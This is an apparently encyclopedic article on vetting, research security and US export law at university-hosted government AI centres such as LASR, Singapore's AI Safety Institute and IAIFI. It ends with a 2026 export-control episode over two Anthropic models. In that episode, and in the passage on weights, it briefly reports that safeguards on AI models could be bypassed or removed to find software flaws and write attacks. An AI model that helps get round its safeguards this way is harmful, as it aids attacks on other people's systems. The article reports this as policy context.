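# Security Vetting and Academic Openness in Government AI Research Centres at Universities

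## What are university-hosted government AI centres, and why is vetting disputed there?

Governments fund a great deal of artificial intelligence (AI) research at universities, mostly through grants to individual professors and their groups. Sometimes they also set up a university-hosted government AI centre, a standing body with its own name, budget and tasks that is located inside a university or run by one. It may test AI models for a ministry, study how attackers could subvert AI systems, or do basic science that no official has specified in detail.

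The host university usually recruits from many countries and expects its researchers to publish. The government funding the centre may want to know who those researchers are. Personnel vetting means checking a person's background, ties and conduct before giving them access to a project, a place or funding. It is one part of research security, the wider effort to stop people from stealing research, data or know-how, covertly steering it, or passing it to a hostile state. People disagree about which centres and posts need vetting, and about whether checks on people achieve anything that secrecy rules for documents do not already achieve.

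### Three forms of centre

Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a national body for evaluating AI systems, bases its technical work at a university. In 2024 the government gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre, which had opened two years earlier at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). The National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital economy, fund the centre through a S$50 million grant running from October 2022. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies*, which dates from the institute's early days, describes the university centre as both doing the science and working with foreign counterparts. According to the institute's *About Us*, IMDA is now the overall agency. It develops baseline policy, handles dealings with other governments and their institutes, and works with the Digital Trust Centre on the technical side.

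Much of that technical work is joint testing with other countries. The institute translated safety benchmarks with its Japanese counterpart, tested with its Canadian counterpart whether AI models grade other models' answers consistently across languages, and studied with its Korean counterpart how AI agents leak data during routine tasks. Its testing tool, Moonshot, is open source. The research projects listed on the Digital Trust Centre's *About us* page belong to NTU, the National University of Singapore and the state research agency A\*STAR, which presumably employ the researchers. Neither IMDA nor the institute mentions a security clearance or a nationality rule in these accounts, though individual posts may still carry one.

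Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) has a national security purpose. The government announced it at a NATO cyber defence conference in 2024, committing £8.22 million of public money and inviting industry to add more. The academic partners are Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science. They work with GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and its National Cyber Security Centre. Plexal, which manages LASR's relations with industry, also lists the defence ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) as a partner. Oxford began with ten doctoral students across five science departments. *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* describes their work as a university would describe any other doctoral programme, as "fundamental and applied research"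 into the security of AI and machine learning.

The staff rules are less ordinary. Oxford employs its own LASR staff on grant money. The University of Oxford's *LASR Operations Manager* (2025), a job advert, made the appointment conditional on both Security Check, the British clearance for regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting, a far more intrusive inquiry for frequent access to top-secret material. The manager handles budgets, contracts and relations with the funder, so the advert isn't evidence that the doctoral students need clearance too.

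In LASR's public documents, nationality comes up in the choice of partners. The laboratory would look for collaborators first in NATO and the Five Eyes countries (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), according to Security World Market's *UK aims to stay one step ahead with new AI security research*. LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* lists working with academics in Britain and "close allied nations" among the Turing Institute's tasks. The document also offers outsiders LASR's "research insights" and "agreed safeguards" for each partnership, but it states no policy on which results stay internal.

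The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US federal agency that supports civilian science, leads a large network of open, grant-funded AI institutes. AIVO, the network's outreach body, has counted 29 of them. One of the first was the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI), whose researchers apply AI to physics and also use physics to improve AI. It is based in the Laboratory for Nuclear Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with Harvard, Northeastern, Tufts and Boston universities as partners. In 2026 NSF renewed it for five years and raised its annual funding from $4 million to $4.98 million, according to MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute*.

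MIT legally employs IAIFI's postdoctoral fellows, who have wide freedom to choose their topics. In its call for fellows starting in 2027, IAIFI offers to arrange visas for foreign recruits and promises not to discriminate by national or ethnic origin. The only screening the call mentions is a background check that may cover findings of misconduct at earlier employers. By its own count, IAIFI produced more than 300 peer-reviewed papers and more than 200 software packages in its first phase. The University of Maine's *National Science Foundation Policy Update* explains that, for NSF awards from 22 January 2026 onwards, researchers must deposit their papers in a public repository at the time of publication. They previously had up to twelve months.

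Even this form of centre involves some vetting. Under NSF's *Important Notice*, senior and key personnel must certify that they take no part in a malign foreign talent recruitment programme, meaning a foreign scheme that rewards researchers on terms such as secrecy or the unauthorised transfer of results. Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* summarises a further plan, which NSF announced in July 2026. It would bar the same people from collaborating on NSF projects with entities on twelve US restricted-party lists, and from holding posts at those entities or taking their research support while the award lasts. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that by December NSF had weakened its proposals, but research organisations were still objecting.

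A centre can take defence money and still be open. NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research*, a call for proposals for new institutes, lists the US defence department's research office as a funding partner, along with Intel and the bank Capital One.

### People, projects and publications

When universities and governments argue about whether a centre is open, they may be arguing about any of three kinds of control. Controls on people limit who may join, through clearances, nationality rules or checks on outside ties. Controls on projects govern which work the centre takes on, with which partners, and whether any of it is classified (formally secret under government rules). Controls on publications let someone other than the researchers delay, edit or block a paper.

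Harvard University's *Openness in Research Policy* (2014) limits which projects the university accepts. It rules out classified research and any contract that requires a sponsor to approve publications. MIT's *In the Public Interest* (2002), a faculty committee report, also addressed restrictions on people. It recommended that no classified research take place on campus and that no student should need a security clearance for thesis research. The committee favoured continuing classified work at MIT in special facilities separate from the open campus.

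A centre can be strict on one of these and relaxed on the others. LASR can require a high clearance for its operations manager while an Oxford student on the same programme writes an ordinary thesis. NSF's July 2026 plan would limit the choice of collaborators at institutes whose papers NSF wants made public sooner.

The controls also affect one another, sometimes in ways the people signing a contract do not expect. US export law generally does not apply to the results of fundamental research, provided the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A professor who lets a sponsor veto a paper may therefore lose this exemption and need a government licence to share the technology with some foreign members of the group.

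### The 1985 directive

American policy on these questions still rests on a short Cold War document, National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The Soviet Union and its allies were acquiring advanced American technology for their armed forces, and officials disagreed about whether open science was helping them. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* traces the argument to the Bucy report, a 1976 report by a Pentagon advisory board. In 1982 the Pentagon and NSF sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Corson's panel found that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union by many routes, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. In February 1983 President Reagan ordered a study of the whole field of technology transfer in the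 White House's *National Security Study Directive on US Technology Transfer Policy*.

The White House issued its directive on university research, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), on 21 September 1985. It defines fundamental research as basic or applied work in science and engineering whose results are normally "published and shared broadly" among scientists. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, whose results are ordinarily restricted. The definition does not depend on the subject, so a study of how to fool a military image classifier can be fundamental research if its results would normally be published, but not if it is done inside a company that keeps its results to itself.

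Under this rule, an agency must decide whether work needs classification before awarding a grant or contract. If it does, the agency controls the results through the standard procedures for secret material. If it does not, nobody may restrict how the researchers conduct or report the work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". An official therefore cannot leave research unclassified and then ask the university to keep it quiet. Agencies must also review their awards periodically, so a project that began in the open can become classified later.

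Scientists had fought for this and were pleased with it. But it limited how the government could control research more than how much it could control, because the government had also made classification easier. Officials once had to show that disclosure would cause "identifiable damage" to national security. The Harvard Crimson's *Research Battle Leads to Policy Flip* (1985) reported that they now had to show only that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, and that they were to classify borderline cases. Harvard accepted no classified work, so its researchers could not do a project there if the government classified it.

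The exception for statutes matters at least as much, because NSDD-189 is a presidential policy that Congress can override and has overridden. In 2001 COGR, an association of research universities, noted that Congress had moved all satellites, including research satellites and related data, from the Commerce Department's export rules to the stricter military ones. A 2026 Senate bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, would forbid using federal research awards for any collaboration with an entity on a US restricted list. If it passed, a university could not rely on NSDD-189 to avoid the ban.

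The directive remains in force. The Pentagon endorsed its principle in a later memorandum on contracted research, which the Association of American Universities circulated as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. In *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (March 2026), the law firm Mayer Brown still treated the directive as current but warned that its central premise, that open university research is a strategic advantage, was under pressure.

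It is less clear whether the directive applies to vetting. It concerns the flow of information. COGR read it as ruling out restrictions on "participation, access, or dissemination", which goes further than the directive's own phrase, "conduct or reporting". A funder that rejects an applicant because of a post at a foreign military university has not classified or censored anything. Whether it has restricted the "conduct" of research depends on how one reads a word chosen in 1985 with documents in mind. Pressure on a university's partnerships raises the same difficulty. Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that in October 2026 the Pentagon told 30 universities to review their ties with foreign institutions or risk their federal funding.

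### The arguments for openness and for vetting

The first argument for openness is recruitment. Much of the AI talent that any country could recruit is foreign, and a clearance rule excludes candidates before anyone has read their work. The US government accepts part of this argument even for defence-related fields. In August 2026 it promised to attract and retain "top-tier global talent" in them, a year after an official strategy had stated that global talent "undercuts American workers", according to Graham (2026), in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*. Openness also helps to catch errors, because outsiders can rerun published tests and find mistakes. Singapore's joint exercises would be hard to run if each institute hid its methods from the others. Openness also speeds up research, because researchers can build on results sooner when they can see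 them. MIT's committee argued in 2002 that limits on results and on individual access would themselves damage national security by slowing science and, as MIT News reported, would create "two separate classes of individuals on campus". Rebecca Keiser, then NSF's head of research security, argued similarly in 2024 that the country could not keep its scientific lead if it were "fixated on achieving zero risk"; Mervis (2026), in *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, recalled the remark when NSF changed course. These are judgements by experienced people, and MIT had an interest in the answer.

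The case for vetting is that people carry much of the important knowledge, and secrecy rules for documents don't cover it. Technology can pass to someone through access, training or collaboration, as Mayer Brown notes, without any file changing hands. A researcher who spends two years in a laboratory learns which approaches failed and how to make the successful ones work, and little of that is published in journals. This knowledge is hard to control once the researcher leaves. Members of Congress considered requiring universities to track some researchers after they left Pentagon-funded projects and report any later work with designated foreign entities, but the proposal did not become law. Classification also tends to come too late. An agency is supposed to decide whether to classify research before making the award, when nobody has the results, and the White House's *National Security Science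 & Technology Strategy* (2026) acknowledges "significant uncertainty" about how and when some fast-moving technologies will affect security. If officials classify the work halfway through, everyone on the project already knows what it has found, including anyone who would have failed a clearance. How much vetting this argument justifies depends on the centre. It is persuasive for a post at LASR that involves regular contact with an intelligence agency's sensitive information. At IAIFI, a hostile state that placed a fellow would get an early look at papers that will be published anyway, plus whatever the group never writes down, and the value of that unwritten knowledge is very hard to estimate.

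## What are governments trying to protect, and from whom?

Publishing an AI paper reveals much of what a thief might want. The paper explains the method, and the authors often release their code and data with it, since journals may reject work without them. A stolen method is therefore worth most in the months before publication, when a rival could use it first or patent it. After publication, the project still has its unreleased code, its records of what failed, any data too sensitive to share, and the researchers' skill.

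Sensitive data can keep its value for years, so patient records or a defence ministry's sensor images may be as useful to a hostile state after the research is published as before. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute warned that such data could also offer insights into defence planning and intelligence work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers*. They were also concerned about defensive tools. ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations* gives the example of a tool built to counter the misuse of AI, which an attacker could study to learn how to evade detection. But publishing such a tool would help an attacker about as much as stealing it would.

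A trained model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it, and can often remove its safeguards. Many university groups publish their own models' weights. But a centre that tests AI for a government may have access to companies' unreleased models, which could easily be worth more than anything the university made. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, found weak controls on outside evaluators' access. Evaluators may keep that access indefinitely because there are no standard procedures for revoking it, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

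### The Turing Institute's study

In 2025 the Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security published *Securing the UK's AI Research Ecosystem*, written with academics at Cardiff University. DIGIT's *UK's AI Research Ecosystem Needs Heightened Security, Report Finds* calls it the first study of its kind to focus on AI. The researchers named China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as the greatest threats. They argued that the habit of publishing data and methods creates "an inherent vulnerability in academic culture", and that informal sharing of early results makes it worse.

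Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025) reports that academics have little reason to follow the government's security guidance, which isn't binding and involves many departments. Checking a foreign partner takes a lot of time, and academics must do it "without a clear view of the current threats". Researchers who are short of money may also accept funding from dubious sources, or leave for better-paid jobs at organisations that pass on what the researchers know.

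All of this concerns how research could be lost. Neither Cardiff's nor the trade press's account of the study gives a count of actual thefts, possibly because cases are classified. Say's *Alan Turing Institute warns of security risk to AI research* reports that the researchers, in one of their 13 recommendations, urged the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises British organisations on state threats, to declassify and publish cases that the authorities had intercepted or disrupted.

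Other recommendations would give academics better information. The government would regularly advise them which foreign institutions are high-risk, and universities would share their checks on partners in a central repository. New staff and postgraduates would have to take security training before their institution could receive grants. None of these measures excludes people by nationality. The proposal that would affect openness most is for the major AI journals to adopt a standard risk assessment to use before publishing a paper.

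### How research leaves a university

Hacking is a well-documented route. According to ITPro, Microsoft reported that almost half of British higher education institutions faced breaches or attacks every week. In late 2018 a "successful and sophisticated" attack on the Australian National University led to a data breach, which *Managing risks in internationalisation* cites as a warning to British universities. But many hackers are criminals looking for money. *The cyber threat to universities*, an older assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes organised crime as a serious threat to the country alongside state-sponsored attacks. None of this evidence shows that AI research was taken. It also does little to support vetting, since background checks on staff won't stop an intruder who logs in from abroad with a stolen password.

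A foreign state can also pay for the research it wants, sometimes through an organisation that hides its involvement. On 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, published an alert about the China General Technology Research Institute, which it said existed mainly to fund academic research that improves the spying capability of China's Ministry of State Security. More than 100 UK-based academics had contributed to the institute's projects, on topics including AI, cybersecurity and ways of hiding messages, according to *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated".

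This is the most direct official allegation about university AI research. MI5 has sources that outsiders lack, but outsiders must take its word for the link to the ministry. Even if MI5 is right, the academics may not have known who was paying, and they contributed to the projects, so no one had to steal from them.

Undisclosed contracts raise a similar problem. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), collects Chinese government directives on the subject. One encourages Chinese scholars abroad to hold part-time posts in China, to do commissioned research for Chinese organisations while abroad, and to patent in China what they discover at foreign institutions. The directives are good evidence of what Beijing wants, but they don't show how many scholars complied or how many hid it from their employers. The best-known American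 cases are about concealment. In May 2026, for example, investigators accused a former University of Michigan researcher of hiding military drone work on visa applications (Terrill, 2026, *Former University of Michigan researcher accused of hiding Chinese military drone ties*).

Joint institutes move part of the partnership to China, where Chinese law applies. The committee's majority staff argued in *Joint Institutes, Divided Loyalties* (2025) that Chinese funding and Chinese-majority boards let Beijing set the institutes' priorities. Georgia Tech's institute in Shenzhen received over $8.5 million in startup funding, of which the university contributed $28,000. The University of California, Berkeley's institute with Tsinghua University had secured more than $220 million from the Shenzhen government by 2018. After the committee questioned nine universities about such institutes, eight closed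 theirs.

The closures are weak evidence that technology had leaked, because a university under investigation by Congress has reasons to leave a partnership whether or not anything went wrong there. Georgia Tech called the allegations "unsubstantiated" and said its institute taught students and did no research, according to ABC News' *US-China research has given Beijing's military technology a boost, House GOP says*. It withdrew anyway, because the US Commerce Department had accused its partner, Tianjin University, of stealing trade secrets. Berkeley also disputed many of the findings, the San Juan Daily Star reported.

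Visiting scholars and students can take research without breaking in, because the host gives them access. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes a case at Duke University, where a laboratory with US Air Force funding built a prototype "invisibility cloak" against microwaves in 2006. A Chinese doctoral student on the project encouraged the group to work with a laboratory in China, and Duke's faculty agreed. The student then allegedly passed proprietary research to China, causing Duke to lose patent and licensing income and the chance to publish some of its own findings first. The case is old and did not involve AI, but it shows a difficulty with vetting. The student had legitimate access and the faculty had approved the collaboration, so a check on arrival might have found nothing wrong.

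Recruitment after a project ends is the hardest route to police, because a researcher who takes a job abroad usually breaks no law. History suggests it can matter a great deal. Under a 1950 agreement, the Soviet Union took in tens of thousands of Chinese students, scientists and technicians, in fields including nuclear physics. *From Ph.D. to PLA* (2025) notes that many who returned became core contributors to China's nuclear weapons and satellite programme. The Soviet government had agreed to train them and also sent experts to China, so the episode can't show how much a rival would learn from one AI researcher who changes jobs.

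### Counting papers and affiliations

Most of the numbers in this debate come from publication records. In a 2024 report, *CCP on the Quad*, Republican members of two House committees counted more than 8,800 papers from 2014 to 2024 that had US government funding and co-authors in China. More than 2,000 Pentagon-funded papers had co-authors directly affiliated with China's defence research and industry, according to Fox News' *Hundreds of millions of US research dollars may have aided Chinese military*.

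In *Fox in the Henhouse*, the House Select Committee on the CCP updated the count. It found about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and involved Chinese partners. Over 700 of them had partners linked to the defence sector, though the committee's press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), puts that figure at about 800. The release puts the funding for all the papers at more than $2.5 billion. The committee later examined research funded by the Energy Department in *Containment Breach* and again listed AI and machine learning among the fields.

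One of the committee's examples is close to AI. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and Arizona State University wrote a 2025 paper with colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Beihang University, which has close ties to the Chinese military. They studied Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of a series of choices whose outcomes are partly random. The US Navy had funded the work under a grant for planning the missions of autonomous swarms that can withstand attack. The committee understandably objected, although Beihang could have read the mathematics in the published paper without contributing to it. The extra loss would be whatever Beihang's researchers learned by working with the Americans, which a count of papers can't measure.

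The count also combines very different partners. The committee's definition of the defence sector covers both the Chinese military's own university and any university that China's defence-industry agency helps to administer, such as Shanghai Jiao Tong, so a paper written with either adds one to the total.

The committee has stronger evidence outside AI. According to a document it obtained, attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a 12-year partnership with an American professor helped China develop materials for advanced weapons. The professor had also worked on Pentagon-funded research. If the document is genuine and accurate, open collaboration can help a foreign military without any theft. The document may exaggerate, since institutions tend to praise their own projects, but it describes a benefit, while most of the publication data only shows that people worked together.

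In *Research Security in U.S. Federally Funded Science* (October 2026), Xueying Han of Digital Science, a company that sells research databases and research-security tools, examined all federally funded American research from 2016 to 2025, more than 3 million papers. Han checked the authors' affiliations against lists of restricted entities kept by the US and allied governments. Of the researchers linked to both a restricted entity and a US institution, 48.2%, or 14,549 people, held the US affiliation for 24 months or less. This implies that about 30,000 people had both links, out of roughly 1.9 million with a US affiliation. Han worries that existing disclosure rules may miss an earlier post at a restricted entity, because visiting scholars usually list only their American host while they are there.

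An affiliation does not prove theft, and Han's total, which covers every field, would include someone who spent a year in America on work that was published in full and then went home. Digital Science also stands to gain if universities decide to screen more visitors, although some of Han's results do little to support more screening. The share of federally supported papers with a restricted-entity affiliation fell by 30% between 2018 and 2025, and only 2% of researchers held both kinds of affiliation in the same year. Han's figures do not independently confirm the House committee's, because the committee also used Digital Science's database, as the company announced.

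### Proven cases and the problem of under-reporting

Very few, if any, proven cases of someone taking AI research from a university are public. Duke's cloak research was in microwave physics, and the alleged theft has not been proven. MI5's alert concerns funding. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) reports that in September 2026 US officials accused Chinese firms of copying American AI from companies, not universities, through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers.

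Security specialists reply that universities and governments keep most incidents quiet, as the security researcher Neil Ashdown argues in a guest commentary for RUSI, *The Government Needs to Send a Wake-Up Call on Research Security*. In April 2024 Chinese officials threatened staff at Sheffield Hallam University to make the university halt a research project, and someone interfered with its computer systems. The press did not report the case until November 2025, and Ashdown was more surprised that it became public than that it happened. The aim was to stop research rather than acquire it, but a university that kept quiet about such threats could also keep quiet about stolen code.

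Coventry University's Protective Security Lab interviewed British universities about incidents and near misses involving foreign states, and published the results as anonymised case studies in February 2025. They cover informal collaboration and funding as well as intrusions that only technical specialists could spot. The lab wrote them to help other universities learn, and they are probably useful for that. They don't show how common such incidents are, because the lab chose instructive cases and the universities chose what to disclose. RUSI's commentator values the studies but doubts that anonymous cases will persuade many academics.

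Opinion surveys don't settle the matter either. Ashdown cites an analysis which found that only a minority of academics see research as under threat, and that most are largely satisfied with how they handle security. The analysis takes this to mean that governments exaggerate the danger, while Ashdown thinks governments have failed to explain it. The academics' answers fit both readings. The University of Manchester's *European research security threats and responses* (2026) also covers perceptions of the threat, in fields from AI to materials science.

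Because of under-reporting, the shortage of public cases is weak evidence that universities are safe. If victims stay silent and agencies classify what they know, few cases would come to light whether thefts were common or rare, so under-reporting doesn't show how many there are. It also doesn't show that the hidden cases involve AI, or that vetting would have prevented them, since some may be break-ins by people who never applied for a post. Governments hold much of the missing evidence, and both Ashdown and the Turing Institute's researchers have asked the British government to publish more of it. To help a centre decide whom to vet, a published case would need to include what was taken, how the person got access, and whether the information was due to be published anyway.

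## When does sharing AI research with a foreign colleague count as an export?

US export law restricts the sharing of some research, whether or not anyone suspects the recipient of working for a foreign state. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items, meaning civilian goods, software and know-how that also have military uses. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items. University AI groups mostly deal with the EAR.

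Emailing controlled code to a co-author in Beijing is an export because it sends the code out of the country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's Export Administration Regulations (15 CFR 734.13), releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is also treated as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A professor can therefore break export law in a conversation with a foreign colleague in the same American laboratory.

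### The legal test

A university has to work out whether the EAR controls the item, whether anyone is releasing it, whether the recipient is a foreign person and whether an exclusion applies. If no exclusion applies, it also has to work out whether the release needs a licence.

Under the EAR, "technology" means only the information needed to develop, produce or use a product or software. BIS sorts the items it considers most sensitive into numbered categories on the Commerce Control List, each with its own reasons for control. Researchers can usually share items that the EAR covers but the list does not name, except with sanctioned countries, blacklisted organisations and certain military users. The EAR does not cover published information, apart from some encryption software.

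The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release as an inspection by a foreign person that reveals controlled technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of either. Explaining a method at a whiteboard can therefore be a release. Operating a machine is generally not, according to export guidance from the University of Pittsburgh, because a user does not normally learn how to build it. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the compiled form of a program, which computers run but people can hardly read. A foreign student in an American laboratory may thus run a controlled program even if she would need a licence to read its source code. The exclusion does not apply to sending the same compiled program to a colleague abroad, which is an ordinary export.

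A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident (green card holder) or a protected refugee or asylee, so a student on a visa is a foreign person. Under the EAR, only the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency matters, so a researcher born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The ITAR is stricter, and every citizenship the person has ever held matters.

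Whether the release needs a licence depends on the item's category and the person's country. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that licence exceptions let nationals of partner countries receive some controlled technology, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, the largest group of foreign-trained elite AI researchers. Each application covers one person and includes a CV, which officials check for signs that the technology might end up elsewhere. The employer must keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Officials may approve the application on condition that the employer follows a technology control plan, which sets out who may access the technology and with what checks. Under the ITAR, the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

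### The fundamental research exclusion

Most university groups never apply for a licence, because the export rules contain an exclusion that puts the policy of NSDD-189 into effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (15 CFR 734.8) excludes technology and software from the EAR if they come out of fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish them. The exclusion covers what arises during the research, such as the group's discussions and unfinished code, as well as the final paper. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

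The exclusion does not cover what researchers bring into the project. If a company lends the group controlled source code, the code stays under the EAR even if the group publishes every result. So does controlled equipment. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, a guide for research administrators, also rules out the exclusion for research conducted abroad and for collaborations with prohibited parties or embargoed countries. Section 734.8 does not limit where the research takes place, so the university's restriction on work abroad is probably either caution or a rule carried over from the ITAR, whose exclusion refers to universities in the United States.

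The exclusion also requires that researchers be free to publish. A sponsor may briefly delay a paper to protect a patent, or review it to make sure it doesn't reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. If the sponsor can refuse publication for any other reason, the exclusion no longer applies.

BIS lets scientists at a federal agency or a Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) keep the exclusion when they go through their employer's own review before publication. The government pays for an FFRDC, and an outside organisation runs it. Carnegie Mellon University, for example, runs the Software Engineering Institute for the Pentagon. An ordinary campus group could lose the exclusion by accepting the same review, so a government that wants to check a university centre's papers has reason to set it up as an FFRDC.

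Limits on nationality are harder to interpret. Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory that the University of California manages, tells its staff that they lose the exclusion if they accept citizenship-based restrictions on who may join the team. BIS's notes are less absolute. They list restrictions on non-citizens' participation among the "specific national security controls" that a government funder may impose, and they allow the results to qualify once the researchers have satisfied all such controls and are free to publish. Under the ITAR, by contrast, government-funded research does not count as fundamental if specific controls on access and dissemination apply to it, according to guidance from Oklahoma State University. Berkeley Lab's simpler rule is safer for a scientist who may not know which regulations apply.

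A contract clause that only reminds researchers that export law applies, or that the government may classify the work later, is not a specific control and does not remove the exclusion. But researchers can lose the exclusion without any contract. If they decide to keep a result secret, it comes under the EAR, provided that it is the kind of thing the EAR covers. This is true even if they have good motives, so a group that withholds dangerous attack code may have to work out which of its own members are allowed to see it.

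### One student under two contracts

Suppose a federal agency pays an American university to develop an AI system that recognises vehicles in radar images. A Chinese citizen on a student visa joins the project as a doctoral student. The university's export office has checked the work against the Commerce Control List and concluded that the new code and know-how would need a licence for China if the EAR applied to them.

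The original contract lets the group publish whatever it likes. The student reads the code, writes some of it and argues about it in weekly meetings. This would be a series of deemed exports to China, but the group intends to publish the work, so the exclusion takes it out of the EAR and she needs no licence. The only restriction is on an older image-processing program that the agency has lent the group. She may run the compiled program, but its source code is controlled and is an input to the research, so she would need a licence to read it.

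When the contract comes up for renewal, the agency adds a sentence requiring its written approval before the group publishes anything. The research and the student have not changed, but because the group is no longer free to publish, its new code and know-how come under the EAR. If a colleague explains the latest method to her, that counts as an export to China. The university must apply for a licence in her name and keep her out of the controlled work until BIS decides. If the agency later approves a paper without conditions, the technology in it qualifies for the exclusion again, but by then she has missed the months in which the others wrote it.

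She would not need a licence if she held a green card, and probably would not need one if the technology were not on the control list. The exclusion would also have still applied if the agency had asked only for thirty days to look for its own confidential data. An approval clause therefore does the most harm to groups whose work is close to a listed category. Much university AI research is not, so a foreign student could often continue working even if the exclusion no longer applied. But the university would have to classify the work to find out whether she could, and it is liable if it classifies the work incorrectly.

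### How AI came under the rules

BIS was slow to write controls for AI itself. In January 2020 it listed one narrow kind of software, which trains a neural network to find objects in satellite and aerial images. The listing covered only software that let a user do all of the following through its functions: mark examples of an object in a graphical interface, adjust those examples for scale, colour and rotation, train the network on them, and use the network to find the object in new images. It did not affect a student who trained an image classifier with ordinary open-source tools. Exporting the listed software to any country except Canada required a licence. BIS put it in a holding category for items that it wants to control quickly, where a listing lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item elsewhere.

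In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled model weights as well as exports of advanced chips. The weight controls covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a scale only the largest companies could afford, and exempted models whose developers had published the weights. University groups were therefore unlikely to create a controlled model, but a centre that received a company's weights for testing could have held one.

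The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) more cautiously describes a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, the government had stopped applying its only general control on model weights, and a year later it had no list entry to rely on when it wanted to restrict a particular model.

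### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before providing two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Press reports traced the decision to another American company, which had told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

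The document was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to impose a licence requirement on a single company without changing the published rules. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement that deemed exports no longer needed a licence either. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one.

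Lawyers disagreed about whether the government had this power. The letter cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on military-intelligence users that applies to named countries, but Lutnick was using it to restrict people from every country. The larger question was whether using a model counts as receiving it, since a Fable user gets answers without ever seeing the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown points to BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on the bureau's website, under which remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that authority.

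The government's best reply is probably that access makes distillation possible, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities that way. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to object code, the compiled form of a program, which the deemed-export rule does not cover even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The comparison is sound as a reading of the regulation but less convincing about the danger, because someone who wants to attack a computer network needs only the model's answers, not a copy of the model. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a theory that better fits that danger, under which an individual answer is controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. But the letter named the models, not particular answers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada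 sued on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew the letter.

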